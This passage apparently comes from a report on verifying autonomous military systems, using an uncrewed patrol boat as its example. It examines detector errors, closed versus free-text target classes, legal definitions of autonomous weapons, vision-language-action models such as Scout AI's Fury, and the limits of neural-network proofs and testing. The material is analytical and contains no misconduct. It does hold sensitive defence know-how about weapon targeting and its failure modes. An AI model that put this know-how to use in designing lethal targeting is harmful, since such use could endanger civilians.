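| Perception | Safe in clear weather, of 9 | Safe in rain and fog, of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 9 | 45 |
| Learned | 9 | 0 |
| Learned, with correction | 9 | 33 |

Changing the road or the controller never stopped the uncorrected system from failing, so the weather was a shared cause of failure that voting over frames can't remove. The correction fixed 33 of the 45 failures and lengthened the journeys by only 2.8% on average. In the other 12, the contract was wrong. Miao and colleagues had trained a neural network on about 5,000 pairs of true states and outputs to estimate the possible states. On unseen data, its estimate included the true state 91.2% of the time, but their safety theorem requires 100%.

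Contracts work better for distances than for classes. If the contract lets the detector label a car ferry "landing craft", engineers can't prove that this label will never cause the boat to engage a ferry. If the contract forbids the error, the proof is possible, but the contract is false if the detector mislabels even one ferry because of its unusual ramp.

A contract also covers only the conditions that experts listed in advance. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) try to measure how far a guarantee carries over to new conditions. They build a model with a range for each probability and calculate the lowest chance of success within those ranges. They then use data from the new environment to estimate how likely it is that the model still applies. The result is a nested statement such as "We are 80% confident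 that the boat completes its mission with a probability of at least 95%." This is more informative than a guarantee that stops holding without warning. But the method needs recorded runs from the new environment, which are not available on the first day of a war.

Another method replaces the camera with a learned imitation. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) computes bounds on the imitation's possible outputs and traces their effect through the controller and the vehicle's motion. The bounds apply to the real boat only if the imitation can produce whatever the real camera might, including images of plywood ramps.

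### Logics that judge the detector's output

Engineers can look for signs of the detector's errors instead of predicting them. The logic in *PerceMon* (2021) extends temporal logic to the objects in each video frame, including their classes, scores, tracking numbers and boxes. A rule might require that a contact labelled "landing craft" keep that label until it leaves the image. PerceMon checks such rules while the system runs, whereas the tools in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) check recorded data.

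The paper on momentary misses supplies a rule with numbers. It flags a frame if the score is below 0.6 and at most 90% of the previous frame's score, while the frames on either side score at least 0.5. Applied to two contacts, it would work like this:

| Contact | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing craft, briefly hidden by spray | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.87 | Frame 3 |
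| Car ferry, mistaken for a landing craft | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.93 | No |

The rule flags the real landing craft and passes the ferry. Consistency checks assume that errors make the output erratic, but a good decoy produces steady output. The checks are still useful for detecting a dirty lens or a failing tracker.

### Which propositions need learned perception?

Much of the patrol order doesn't depend on a neural network:

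| Proposition | Evidence | Learned model needed? | How an enemy could interfere |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is after 20:00 | Clock | No | With difficulty |
| Fuel is below a fifth | Gauge | No | With difficulty |
| The boat is in the fishing zone | Satellite position, compass, speed log | No | Jamming or false signals |
| The officer has confirmed contact 7 | Authenticated message | No | Jamming, or misleading the officer |
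| A vessel is within two kilometres | Radar | Little or none | Reflectors that imitate a ship |
| Contact 7 is a landing craft | Camera and detector | Yes | Camouflage and decoys |
| Contact 7 is hostile | Class, behaviour, intelligence reports | Yes, with no agreed test | Posing as a civilian vessel |
| Contact 7 is surrendering | Images over time, radio | Yes, with few examples for training | Pretending to surrender |

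The last two rows, hostility and surrender, are harder than the landing craft row above them. Any naval officer could correctly label a photograph of a landing craft. Hostility depends on what the crew intends, so engineers have no reliable labels to measure an error rate with. Surrender is observable in principle, but crews may signal it with a flag, by radio or by abandoning ship, and either missing a surrender or wrongly detecting one can kill people.

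Three of the officer's five demands, as written, need little or no learned perception. The boat can use its position and clock to check whether it has visited the search cells, stayed out of the fishing zone and returned before dark. In practice, these demands can still depend on perception. A boat that crosses cell 12 in thick fog satisfies "F cell12" even though its camera could not have found anything there. If the officer wants the boat to avoid the fishing fleet rather than a fixed area on the chart, the boat must also detect vessels.

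"Report any landing craft" depends almost entirely on the detector. It is only one of five demands, but it is the main reason for the patrol.

The hold on engagement depends partly on learned perception. Software can check with near certainty that an authenticated confirmation for contact 7 has arrived, but it relies on the tracker to establish that contact 7 is still the same vessel. If a landing craft and a ferry cross in front of the camera and the tracker swaps their numbers, the officer's confirmation for the landing craft will apply to the ferry. A formula with separate propositions for each contact would not detect the swap.

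The confirmation also depends on what the officer was shown and how long the officer had to look. GZERO Media (2026) cites Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson as saying that Maven, the US military's main AI targeting platform, could process around 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 afterwards. The higher figure is one target every 17 seconds, though many people share the work. Manson says the ability to cross-check is eroding while commanders formally keep the final decision. In a specification, "confirm" is true whether the officer took two seconds or two minutes.

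### Detectors with an open vocabulary

With an open-vocabulary detector, each new phrase creates a new perception predicate. These detectors handle unfamiliar objects better than conventional ones do. In the street-scene tests, Faster R-CNN, a conventional detector, scored under 2.5% on a measure that combines false alarms and misses, where higher is better. All the open-vocabulary models scored far higher.

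These detectors do less well when searching for something rare, as on the patrol, where almost no images contain a landing craft. *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly* (2024) reports that Grounding DINO works well when an object matching the text is known to be in the image, but otherwise tends to produce false alarms. One of the paper's experiments used OWLv2 instead to reduce them, although it missed more objects. *From COCO to COCO-FP* (2024) also shows that Grounding DINO gives relatively high scores to objects outside the requested classes, so raising the score threshold would not remove all the false alarms.

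Longer descriptions can also produce false boxes because, according to *Fine-Grained Open-Vocabulary Object Detection with Fined-Grained Prompts* (2025), the detectors it examined match individual words instead of the whole description. If an officer asked for "a grey ferry with its ramp down", such a detector might box a grey trawler. Grounding DINO and OWLv2 both date from 2023, and newer detectors may handle descriptions better.

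Even a much better detector would leave a gap in the guarantees. With eight fixed classes, engineers can fill in a 64-entry confusion matrix before the boat sails. A phrase that an officer types during the mission has no entry in that matrix, no calibration data and no tested contract. To show with 95% confidence that the detector's false-alarm rate for that phrase is below 0.5%, engineers would need to test it on about 600 representative vessels that do not match the phrase, without a false alarm. At the rate of traffic in the example, encountering that many vessels would take more than two weeks.

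## Does a formal specification keep target classes fixed?

Defenders of the translator design argue that an operator who uses it cannot create a new target class by speaking. Their argument has three premises:

1. A mission specification can contain only words from a fixed vocabulary.
2. Every target word in that vocabulary has a detector that engineers have tested.
3. The language model cannot add words to the vocabulary.

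If all three are true, the conclusion holds for every possible order. A misheard word, a bad translation or a deliberate attempt to trick the language model might select the wrong class, but it would still be one of the eight on the patrol boat's list. Measuring the model's accuracy cannot provide this assurance. A simple program can enforce the limit by comparing the selected class with the list.

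But a specification can be formal without satisfying any of the premises. In the formula G (found → F report), the logic fixes the meaning of G ("always"), F ("eventually") and the arrow, but not of "found". Engineers could link "found" to the landing-craft class or to whatever phrase the officer last typed. The formula and a model checker's proof about it would be the same in both cases.

### Two schemas for one command

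Suppose a command called set_target determines which vessels the boat looks for and presents to the officer for confirmation. Engineers could declare its argument in either of these ways:

```
Closed list
  set_target
    class:         one of "landing_craft", "ferry", "fishing_vessel", ... (eight values)

Free text
  set_target
    description:   text, 1 to 100 characters
```

Both schemas are formal, and a program can check any call against either one. But a free-text target field lets "anything that looks hostile" through to an open-vocabulary detector, and all three premises then fail. The vocabulary includes every phrase of up to 100 characters, nobody has tested a detector for this phrase, and the language model can write any of those phrases in the field. A manufacturer could still truthfully claim that every order passes through a type-checked interface, so a buyer needs to ask what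 type the target argument has.

Free text has an advantage over a closed list of target classes because enemies improvise. If they start landing troops from barges with plywood ramps, an officer with a closed list cannot specify the barges as a target until engineers add and test a class for them. A false alarm in a search mostly wastes the officer's time, so a designer might reasonably allow free text for reporting and require a closed list for engagement.

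That compromise also requires the weapon-control software to check that each target belongs to an approved class. Once the detector has found a vessel from a free-text description, the system labels it "contact 7", and the command to engage contact 7 does not mention a class. Without this check, the free-text description in effect becomes a target class.

The list of classes the boat may attack should also be shorter than the list it can recognise. The boat needs a "ferry" class to distinguish ferries from landing craft, but ferries should not be a valid target. If the recognition and engagement commands share the same eight values, a mistake by the officer or the translator could make ferries the target even though the vocabulary has not changed. Testing the detector on ferries measures how well it recognises them, and does not mean that anyone has approved attacking them.

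### Silent substitution

A closed list causes a different problem when an officer uses a word that isn't on it. Suppose the officer asks for reports of barges. If the software uses constrained decoding, as GraFT does, and each class name is a single token, the result might be:

| Value | Probability before the constraint | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| barge | 0.90 | Not allowed |
| landing_craft | 0.06 | 0.60 |
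| ferry | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| fishing_vessel | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The model gave a high probability to a word outside the list, but it now writes "landing_craft" 60% of the time, and the finished command doesn't show that another word was more likely. The boat then looks for landing craft and ignores barges, and the officer may take the lack of reports to mean that there are no barges in the strait. GinSign would substitute a listed class in the same way.

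Fixing the target classes in a specification keeps the list from changing, but it doesn't ensure that the list matches what the officer meant. US policy calls the worst outcome an "unintended engagement". The 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, defines this as an engagement that damages people or objects "that human operators did not intend to be the targets". If the boat attacked a ferry because the translator had replaced a word, the attack would fit this definition even if the boat had obeyed its specification.

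Designers can reduce the risk by adding a ninth value, "not_listed", which makes the software ask the officer for another word. The model must also learn to use this value, because a model can decline too rarely even when it has the option. The software can also show the officer the change: "You said 'barges'. The boat will look for landing craft." For common synonyms and abbreviations, experts can write a lookup table in advance, so that the language model does not select the value.

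### Who can change the list?

The list of target classes may be fixed during a mission, but somebody has to maintain it between missions. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Aurel Sari, a professor of international law, describes two existing Israeli weapons that work this way. Harpy, a munition that circles over an area until it detects a radar, compares the signal with a stored library of hostile air-defence systems. SPICE-250, a guided bomb, has a mode that learns the characteristics of target types before a strike and matches them against its camera images.

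Front-line troops may do some of the editing of target classes. The British Army's *Strength in swarms* describes an experiment in which soldiers supplied images to a drone swarm's recognition software, and quotes one drone pilot as saying, "We've inputted a significant number of images of battlefield items so far." Soldiers often know better than laboratory staff far from the front what equipment the enemy is currently using. But if the same people train the detector and give the orders, an operator who can't create a target class through a spoken order could still create one by uploading pictures beforehand.

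A class can also change while its name stays the same. Suppose engineers retrain the patrol boat's detector on 300 photographs of improvised barges labelled "landing_craft". The schema still has eight values and every old order remains valid, but the boat now presents vessels for engagement that it would have ignored before. Keeping a class fixed therefore means keeping the detector and its score threshold fixed, as well as its name. One way to do this is to store a cryptographic fingerprint of the tested detector file and prevent the boat from leaving if the installed file doesn't match.

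Diplomats in the GGE on LAWS, a United Nations expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, have considered such changes. Under its *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft from December that later versions have replaced, states should review modifications that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. They should also ensure that the weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters, including through real-time machine learning, without human intervention. A soldier uploading images is human intervention, so only the review provision would cover the upload, and only if somebody judged its effect to be significant.

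Reviews and monitoring need staff. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, which surveyed officials on ten military AI projects, some of them designed to identify targets. Three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The Pentagon division that helps teach staff the guidelines had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. The audit is only indirect evidence about target lists, but monitoring is supposed to catch a detector that drifts from its tested version.

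### What happens when listed words combine?

Even a closed list that nobody edits can produce untested targets if officers can combine its entries. Suppose a schema offers ten yes-or-no attributes, such as "has a ramp", "grey hull", "deck gun" and "near the shore". An order can require, exclude or ignore each one, so there are

3¹⁰ = 59,049

possible descriptions. Every attribute might have its own tested detector, but most of the combinations will never have had a test of their own.

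A computer could run all 59,049 descriptions on the same set of test images, so computing time isn't the obstacle. The difficulty is finding enough vessels that match. The last column below assumes that engineers have images of 10,000 different vessels and that each attribute used cuts the number of matches in half:

| Attributes used | Number of descriptions | Matching vessels in the test set |
|---|---|---|
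| 0 to 2 | 201 | 2,500 to 10,000 |
| 3 or 4 | 4,320 | 625 to 1,250 |
| 5 or 6 | 21,504 | 156 to 313 |
| 7 or 8 | 26,880 | 39 to 78 |
| 9 or 10 | 6,144 | 10 to 20 |

About 92% of the descriptions use five or more attributes. If a description matches ten vessels in the test set and the software recognises all ten, engineers can be 95% confident only that it recognises at least 74% of such vessels. Real attributes also divide traffic unevenly. Few vessels have a deck gun, so many descriptions that require one would match no vessels in the test set.

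Excluded attributes carry a particular risk because failing to detect one can give the boat a false target, whereas failing to detect a required attribute makes it lose a possible target. Suppose an officer describes the target as a vessel with a ramp and no red cross. If the detector misses 10% of red crosses, one in ten ramped vessels that display a red cross will wrongly match the description.

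### Is "truck, near the bridge, after dark" a new class?

A defender of the translator design would call this an existing class with added constraints. The objects that meet all three conditions are a subset of those the detector labels "truck", because the position and time checks can only remove candidates. This suggests a design rule that every description must name an approved class and can add only conditions joined to it by "and". Under that rule, no order can make the vehicle attack something that the approved class alone would have excluded.

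The rule protects little if an approved class is very broad. An officer could start from "vessel" and use the ten attributes to describe nearly any kind of boat. A vessel with a ramp and no deck gun, close to a beach, could easily be a car ferry unloading passengers.

Constraints can also select the conditions in which a detector performs worst. Suppose that 95% of the test images showed daylight scenes, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, and the other 5% showed night scenes, with a rate of 20%. The overall rate is

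0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95%,

which might be good enough for approval. An order restricted to the hours after dark would have a false-alarm rate of 20%, although it uses an approved class and narrows it.

The more basic objection is that a place and time can supply the reason for the attack. An enemy navy's landing craft is a military target anywhere and at any hour. A truck near a bridge after dark is a target only if the officer believes that enemy supplies cross the bridge at night. The officer is then identifying the target mostly by place and time, and a baker's truck on its early round fits the description as well as a supply truck does. One way to tell the cases apart is to remove the constraints and ask whether the bare class would still be an approved target. Enemy landing craft would be, so the constraints only narrow an existing class. Trucks in general would not, so the combination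 of vehicle, place and time works as a new class and should have its own tests and approval.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, makes a related distinction in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). Some objects, such as tanks and warships, are military objectives by nature, while others become objectives through their purpose, use or location. The paper's example of the second kind is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to civilian use. A weapon that targets buses could strike it after the soldiers had left. The ICRC asked the expert group to restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, a limit that it says was in earlier drafts but was removed from the July 2026 draft.

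Under the ICRC's limit, a list for autonomous attack could include enemy landing craft but not trucks or ferries, whatever constraints an officer added. Even landing craft would need care, because civilian operators also use them to carry vehicles and cargo to islands without a pier. A detector trained on shape responds to the ramp, which is the same on military and civilian craft.

Combined descriptions are most disputed when the target is a person. Article 36 (2019), a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, argues that detecting a firearm would not make the person holding it a valid target, even when combined with data on clothing, gestures, height or location. In its view, the decision requires a value judgement about the particular circumstances. The ICRC would prohibit any autonomous weapon whose target profile represents people.

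The term "target profile" helps to settle the dispute about the truck. Moyes (2019), in *'Target profiles' as a basis for rules relating to autonomy*, defines it as the set of conditions under which a system will apply force. Here, the profile includes the bridge and the hour as well as the class, and arguably the detector's score threshold too. The officer's order therefore creates a new profile without adding a new class. If engineers test only classes and lawyers review only classes, they will not have examined all the conditions under which the weapon fires.

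### Choosing a class or pointing at a vessel

An officer can also choose a target by individual designation, which means pointing at one vessel on a screen instead of naming a class. The contractor Auterion told Breaking Defense that an operator picked the three simulated tanks this way in the Swarm Forge experiment of January 2026, although the Pentagon's video suggested that the leader drone chose them. A defence official told DefenseScoop (2026) that one operator "commanded" three types of first-person-view drone carrying live warheads. The official's account doesn't settle which method the operator used, because someone can command drones either by pointing at three particular tanks or by telling them to look for tanks.

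The date of Auterion's strike is also uncertain. Defence Industry Europe's *Auterion demonstrates live-fire drone swarm in U.S. test* places it at Camp Blanding in Florida on 13 January, five days after Breaking Defense's date, though the two outlets may be describing separate runs.

Designating targets individually doesn't keep target classes fixed. An officer can select a ferry, or a type of vessel that no detector covers, and the uncrewed boat will attack it unless other software intervenes. The officer's judgement, rather than a list of permitted classes, limits what can be attacked. But a person has looked at the particular object, which class-based tasking doesn't require. The remaining technical risk is that the tracker switches to another vessel after the officer has chosen one.

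Jamming makes class-based tasking more attractive to commanders. If the boat loses contact with the officer, it can attack only the vessels already designated, whereas an order to engage any landing craft needs no further contact. Recent projects suggest some movement toward class-based tasking. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm ‘crucible’* (2026), the next stage of Swarm Forge seeks tools for locating targets as well as destroying them. The Australian Department of Defence (2026) describes a June trial in England, run with British and US soldiers, in which drones autonomously picked out targets in woodland.

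The patrol order combines the two methods. The detector puts forward only vessels in listed classes, and the officer then confirms each one individually, so a vessel must pass both tests before the boat may engage it. This is stricter than either method alone, but it becomes weaker if the officer can confirm "all of them", because the detector then decides which vessels that includes.

### How do official texts describe target selection?

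The main US policy, the Department of Defense's *Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), classes a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The patrol boat is semi-autonomous because the officer confirms each contact. If its order were "engage any landing craft in the strait", it would be autonomous, even with a closed list of tested classes.

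The policy may soon change. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that. The deadline fell in early September, but no revised directive seems to have been made public by early December. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that a revised US targeting doctrine, approved in April without public disclosure, envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official responded that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets.

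A "specific group of targets" could mean four vessels that an officer has marked or every landing craft in the strait. The UN expert group faced this ambiguity in its own definition. According to a machine-made UN transcript, its chair recorded the understanding that a specific group is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack "have themselves determined", such as a particular formation. If people specify only a category, and the system determines which objects in it to engage, the system still counts as a lethal autonomous weapon. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to another UN transcript.

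On a plain reading, these texts would treat four orders as follows:

| Order | Who picks the individual object | US directive | UN chair's understanding | ICRC's limit on target types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Engage contact 7" | Officer | Semi-autonomous | Outside the definition | Does not apply |
| "Engage the four craft in that formation" | Officer | Semi-autonomous | Outside the definition | Does not apply |
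| "Engage any enemy landing craft in the strait" | Boat | Autonomous | Inside the definition | Within the limit |
| "Engage any truck near the bridge after dark" | Vehicle | Autonomous | Inside the definition | Outside the limit |

The laws of war also require an attacker to direct an attack at a specific military objective. SIPRI (2023), a Swedish peace research institute, reports that experts disagree about whether a class of targets is specific enough. If it is, a closed list of tested military classes answers much of the legal question before the boat leaves its berth.

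Sari argues in his Lieber Institute article that approving a class of targets in advance is not enough to verify a target. He divides the duty to verify into gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the object's legal status, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one described. People can decide in advance that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets, but that does not establish whether the object in front of the sensor is a launcher or, in his example, an ice-cream van. A weapon that selects its own targets has to make that final match itself after activation.

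Sari would allow this if the operator can predict how the machine will perform the task and account for it afterwards. The ICRC holds that people must make the legal determinations themselves. Sari takes this to mean that, before activating the weapon, they must be satisfied that every strike it could make, across the whole area and period, would be lawful. The ICRC therefore wants strict limits on target types, duration and area. Sari objects that nobody can classify a particular object before the weapon has found it. A closed list matters more under the ICRC's approach, because a user can't judge every possible strike beforehand without knowing what the weapon may strike. In a position paper, the ICRC (2026) also warns of a trend towards looser limits on where, and against what, militaries use such weapons.

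Under both approaches, membership of an approved class does not prove that a particular contact is a lawful target. The officer makes the final check under the patrol order by confirming contact 7, whereas the boat's detector would make it under an order to engage any landing craft in the strait.

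## What can be verified when one model goes from words to motion?

Under end-to-end control, one learned model would take the officer's order and the camera images and produce the patrol boat's steering commands. Engineers call this a vision-language-action (VLA) model. The boat would have no formula or list of target classes. Engineers can test such a model and limit what its commands do, but they can't carry out most of the proofs that the translator design allows, because those proofs need a specification.

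### How a vision-language-action model works

*Logic-VLA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses π0.5, a typical model of this kind, to fly a simulated drone. One part of the model, with 2 billion parameters, processes the camera images and the instruction together. A second part, with 300 million parameters, starts from random numbers and adjusts them step by step until they resemble the actions in its training demonstrations. The result is a short series of future positions. The drone follows 40 of these at ten per second, so it flies for four seconds before the model processes new images.

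On the patrol boat, the input and output might look like this:

```
In:    camera images, position, speed, the officer's order
Out:   now              rudder 4° left, throttle 60%
       0.1 s later      rudder 4° left, throttle 60%
       0.2 s later      rudder 3° left, throttle 60%
       ...
```

These commands would be the same whether the boat was turning to avoid the fishing zone, to follow a contact, or because of a shadow on the water. Inside the model, the words "stay out of the fishing zone" affect long lists of numbers that also depend on the images, and no entry stands for the zone. The calculation starts from random numbers, so the same order and images can produce different commands from one run to the next.

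### Scout AI's Fury

The main military example is Fury, from the Californian company Scout AI. Uncrewed Systems calls it a VLA model, while New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones* calls it a family of VLA models. In February 2026 the company released a video of Fury directing a ground vehicle and several drones. Jacobs' *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests* draws on a Wired interview to describe what is apparently the same event. The ground vehicle drove to a waypoint and released its drones, and one drone attacked an unarmed truck with an explosive charge.

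Fury is a chain of models. The sizes below come from Jacobs, and most of the rest from a press release by Scout AI (2026):

| Layer | Output | What a program could check |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator, over 100 billion parameters | A mission plan for the commander to approve | Little, unless the plan has a fixed syntax and meaning |
| Orchestrator | A task for each vehicle, in ordinary language | Little |
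| Orchestrator | Instructions in the format of each vehicle's software | Command names, types and ranges |
| Models on the vehicles, about 10 billion parameters each | Commands to the drive and flight-control systems | Speeds and positions, if the commands state them |
| The vehicles' existing controllers | Motor settings | Stability and limits, by conventional methods |

Systems can therefore be "end-to-end" to different degrees. Fury's upper layers resemble a replanning language model, and its parts exchange text that a navy could store and partly inspect. But ordinary language has no fixed meaning that a model checker could use, and a valid instruction to fly to certain coordinates doesn't include the purpose of the flight. Scout AI doesn't explain how the tasks in ordinary language relate to the formatted instructions.

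The commander's approval, the unmodified flight controllers and the enforcement of "operational authorities" are the company's own claims, and none of these accounts gives a failure rate. The company's statements about human control also differ in emphasis. The February release describes a human operator as "in the loop for supervision", while Scout AI's April funding announcement (2026) calls the demonstration a "fully autonomous, end-to-end strike mission". Both could be true if the commander approved the plan and then only watched. But Fury adjusts its plan during the mission, and the release doesn't mention a second approval.

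Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official whom Jacobs cites, says it is difficult to verify that such models behave reliably. The company expected to need at least another year of development before deployment.

### Proofs about neural networks

The aim of neural-network verification is to prove that a network's output stays acceptable for every input in a given set. The set is often every image that differs from a chosen image by at most 1/255 of the brightness range at each pixel, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image. There are far too many of these to test one by one, so the software calculates bounds on the output.

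Suppose a tiny network has two inputs, a and b, each between 0 and 1. One neuron computes a + b, a second passes on a, and the output is the first minus the second. The output always equals b, so it can't be negative, but simple bounds don't show this:

| Range of a | First neuron | Second neuron | Bounds on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 2 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 1.5 |
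| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 2 | 0.5 to 1 | −0.5 to 1.5 |

The calculation in the first row cannot prove that the output stays above −0.6, because it treats the two neurons as though they could receive different values of a. Splitting the range of a in half gives the proof. The leading tools use tighter bounds that preserve some of the links between neurons, but they still rely on splitting, and the number of cases can double with every split.

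An annual competition shows the current scale. In its 2026 round, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report, the winning tool had these results:

| Network's task | Parameters | Inputs covered | Proved | Disproved | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Ranges of five measurements | 139 | 47 | 0 |
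| Steering a taxiing aircraft by camera | 203,000 | Ranges of position, heading and two variables for the surroundings | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Recognising indoor objects | 466,000 to 7.4 million | Camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Classifying photographs | 138 million | Changes to anything from one pixel to all 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The result in the last row is impressive, but that network has a simpler structure than a VLA model. VLA models generally use transformers, the architecture behind large language models, and transformers are harder to verify. The competition's two small vision transformers had 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. Their designers had reduced the number of layers to make verification feasible, and the networks classified only 60% and 62% of unaltered test images correctly. The drone model has 2.3 billion parameters, about 30,000 times as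 many.

The taxiing network is the closest to a model that turns images into motion. To make it verifiable, researchers joined it to a second network that generates camera images from the aircraft's position. The proofs therefore cover only generated images, and a real camera could produce images they don't cover.

The main difficulty is finding a property worth proving, and faster tools would not remove it. A proof that small changes to an image leave the rudder command unchanged does not show that the command was right. The order "Stay out of the fishing zone" concerns the boat's path, which results from thousands of successive commands. To prove from the network alone that the boat will obey, engineers would have to analyse the network together with the boat's motion and every image its cameras might produce over seven hours.

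### What do 300 trials without a failure show?

Testing needs no access to the inside of the model. Suppose that the boat completes 300 patrols without a failure. If its true failure rate were 1%, the probability of such a run would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049.

A higher failure rate would make the run even less likely. Engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, n trials without a failure support a limit of about 3/n. Lower limits soon become impractical to demonstrate at sea:

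| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failure | Time at one patrol a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 10 months |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 8 years |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 82 years |

A single failure raises the first figure from 299 to 473. Simulation is much faster, but the result applies to the simulated boat rather than the real one. Retraining the model starts the count again, since the new version may fail where the old one didn't.

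The limit also holds only for conditions like those tested. If 270 of the 300 patrols took place by day and 30 by night, the night patrols alone support a limit no lower than 9.5%. An enemy who has watched the trials can choose untested conditions.

The same arithmetic applies to the translator design, but engineers can test its language model and detector separately. Suppose they want to rule out a 1% failure rate for each of ten ways of phrasing an order and each of six kinds of weather. A VLA model receives the words and images together, so they would have to test all 60 combinations, which takes 17,940 trials. With a translator, the wording affects only the translation and the weather affects only what happens at sea. Ten sets of translation trials and six sets of boat trials total 4,784, and the 2,990 translation trials don't need a boat. The failure rates of the two stages add up, so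 the upper limit on the whole system's failure rate would be about 2%. The reduction in trials also disappears if engineers can't keep the stages independent.

### Adding temporal logic to a learned model

A Simplex monitor can enforce position and speed limits on a VLA model, as it can on any other controller. Wang and colleagues also cite work that filters VLA outputs with control barrier functions, but neither method can make the boat search the strait.

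Researchers have recently tried to make learned models follow longer rules of this kind. *Vision-TL-Action* (2026) points out that ordinary VLA models don't take a temporal-logic formula as input. Wang and colleagues added this input, so their drone receives both an instruction and an STL formula, such as a rule that it must reach a certain height within a time limit and then stay above it. They checked 3,000 recorded flights against a large set of formulas and trained the model to imitate flights that satisfied the formula it was given. They then trained it on pairs of similar flights to favour the one that obeyed the rule.

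| Formulas in the test | Runs | Rule kept, original model (%) | Rule kept, new model (%) | Task completed, original (%) | Task completed, new (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 600 | 41.3 | 82.0 | 90.5 | 89.0 |
| Familiar structure, new numbers | 990 | 50.0 | 74.8 | 93.9 | 92.2 |
| New structure | 560 | 56.8 | 82.0 | 89.3 | 87.5 |

The original model never received the formula, so it followed the rule only when its usual route happened to comply. The gains are large and extend to formulas the model had not seen. But in a simulator, with rules that concerned only the drone's coordinates, the new model still broke the rule in 18% to 25% of runs, which would be far too often for a hold on engagement.

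The training method also mattered. A version trained directly for high robustness values satisfied 78.8% of the familiar rules but completed only 45.0% of its tasks. A version that received the formula as text in the instruction, instead of an encoding of its structure, satisfied 66.5% of the familiar rules.

*Beyond Natural-Language Instructions* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the instruction with a formula, which is the only statement of the task that the robot arm receives. On a set of unfamiliar formulas, the model scored 59.6%, against 37.0% for a version that received ordinary language. The measure, Success@256, appears to allow many attempts at each formula, so these aren't success rates for a single run. In a separate test with chains of five tasks, switching to formulas without special pretraining reduced the average number of tasks completed from 3.5 to 2.7. With that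 pretraining, the average was 3.8.

A formula can also select among the model's proposals. In *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (2026), the learned policy proposes several short series of actions, and a second learned model predicts which propositions each would make true. An automaton built from the formula then gives each proposal a score, which is the average value of the states that it might lead to, weighted by probability. Suppose that "search still to do" is worth 0.4, "search done" 0.7 and "order broken" 0:

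| Proposal | Search still to do | Search done | Order broken | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short cut | 20% | 70% | 10% | 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.57 |
| Long way round | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.43 |

With these values, the software takes the shortcut despite a one-in-ten chance of breaking the order. A heavy penalty for broken orders would reverse the choice, but the probabilities would still come from a learned prediction. The method can also adjust the chosen actions to keep the robot farther from an area first identified in the instruction.

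*Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (2026) describes a method that changes the probabilities of the model's actions as little as possible while raising the chance of satisfying an STL formula to a chosen level. The method doesn't depend on the model interpreting the rule correctly, so it is closer to a monitor than to Wang and colleagues' training. A designer would still have to decide what chance of satisfaction is acceptable for each rule, though.

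### The two designs, item by item

| Item | Translator design | End-to-end control |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A specification that software can test for contradictions before departure | The words of the order, or a formula if designers add one as input |
| Target | A class from a closed list, if engineers have closed it | Whatever the model has learned to associate with the words |
| Route | A complete plan, which software can check before departure | A few seconds of motion at a time |
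| Limits | A monitor on position, speed and firing | The same monitor |
| Record | Order, specification, plan, detector labels and commands | Order, images and commands, and any text that passed between models |

The last row would matter if the boat fired on a car ferry. With the translator's record, investigators could see whether the specification permitted the attack, whether the detector had labelled the ferry a landing craft, or whether the officer had confirmed the wrong contact. With a VLA model, they could reproduce the decision from the saved model, images and random numbers, then edit the ferry's ramp out of the images and see whether the model still produced the command to fire. The result would be useful evidence, but it might not show whether the error lay in interpreting the order or identifying the ship. Fury's stored plans and tasks would narrow the question, so the difference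 between the records is one of degree.

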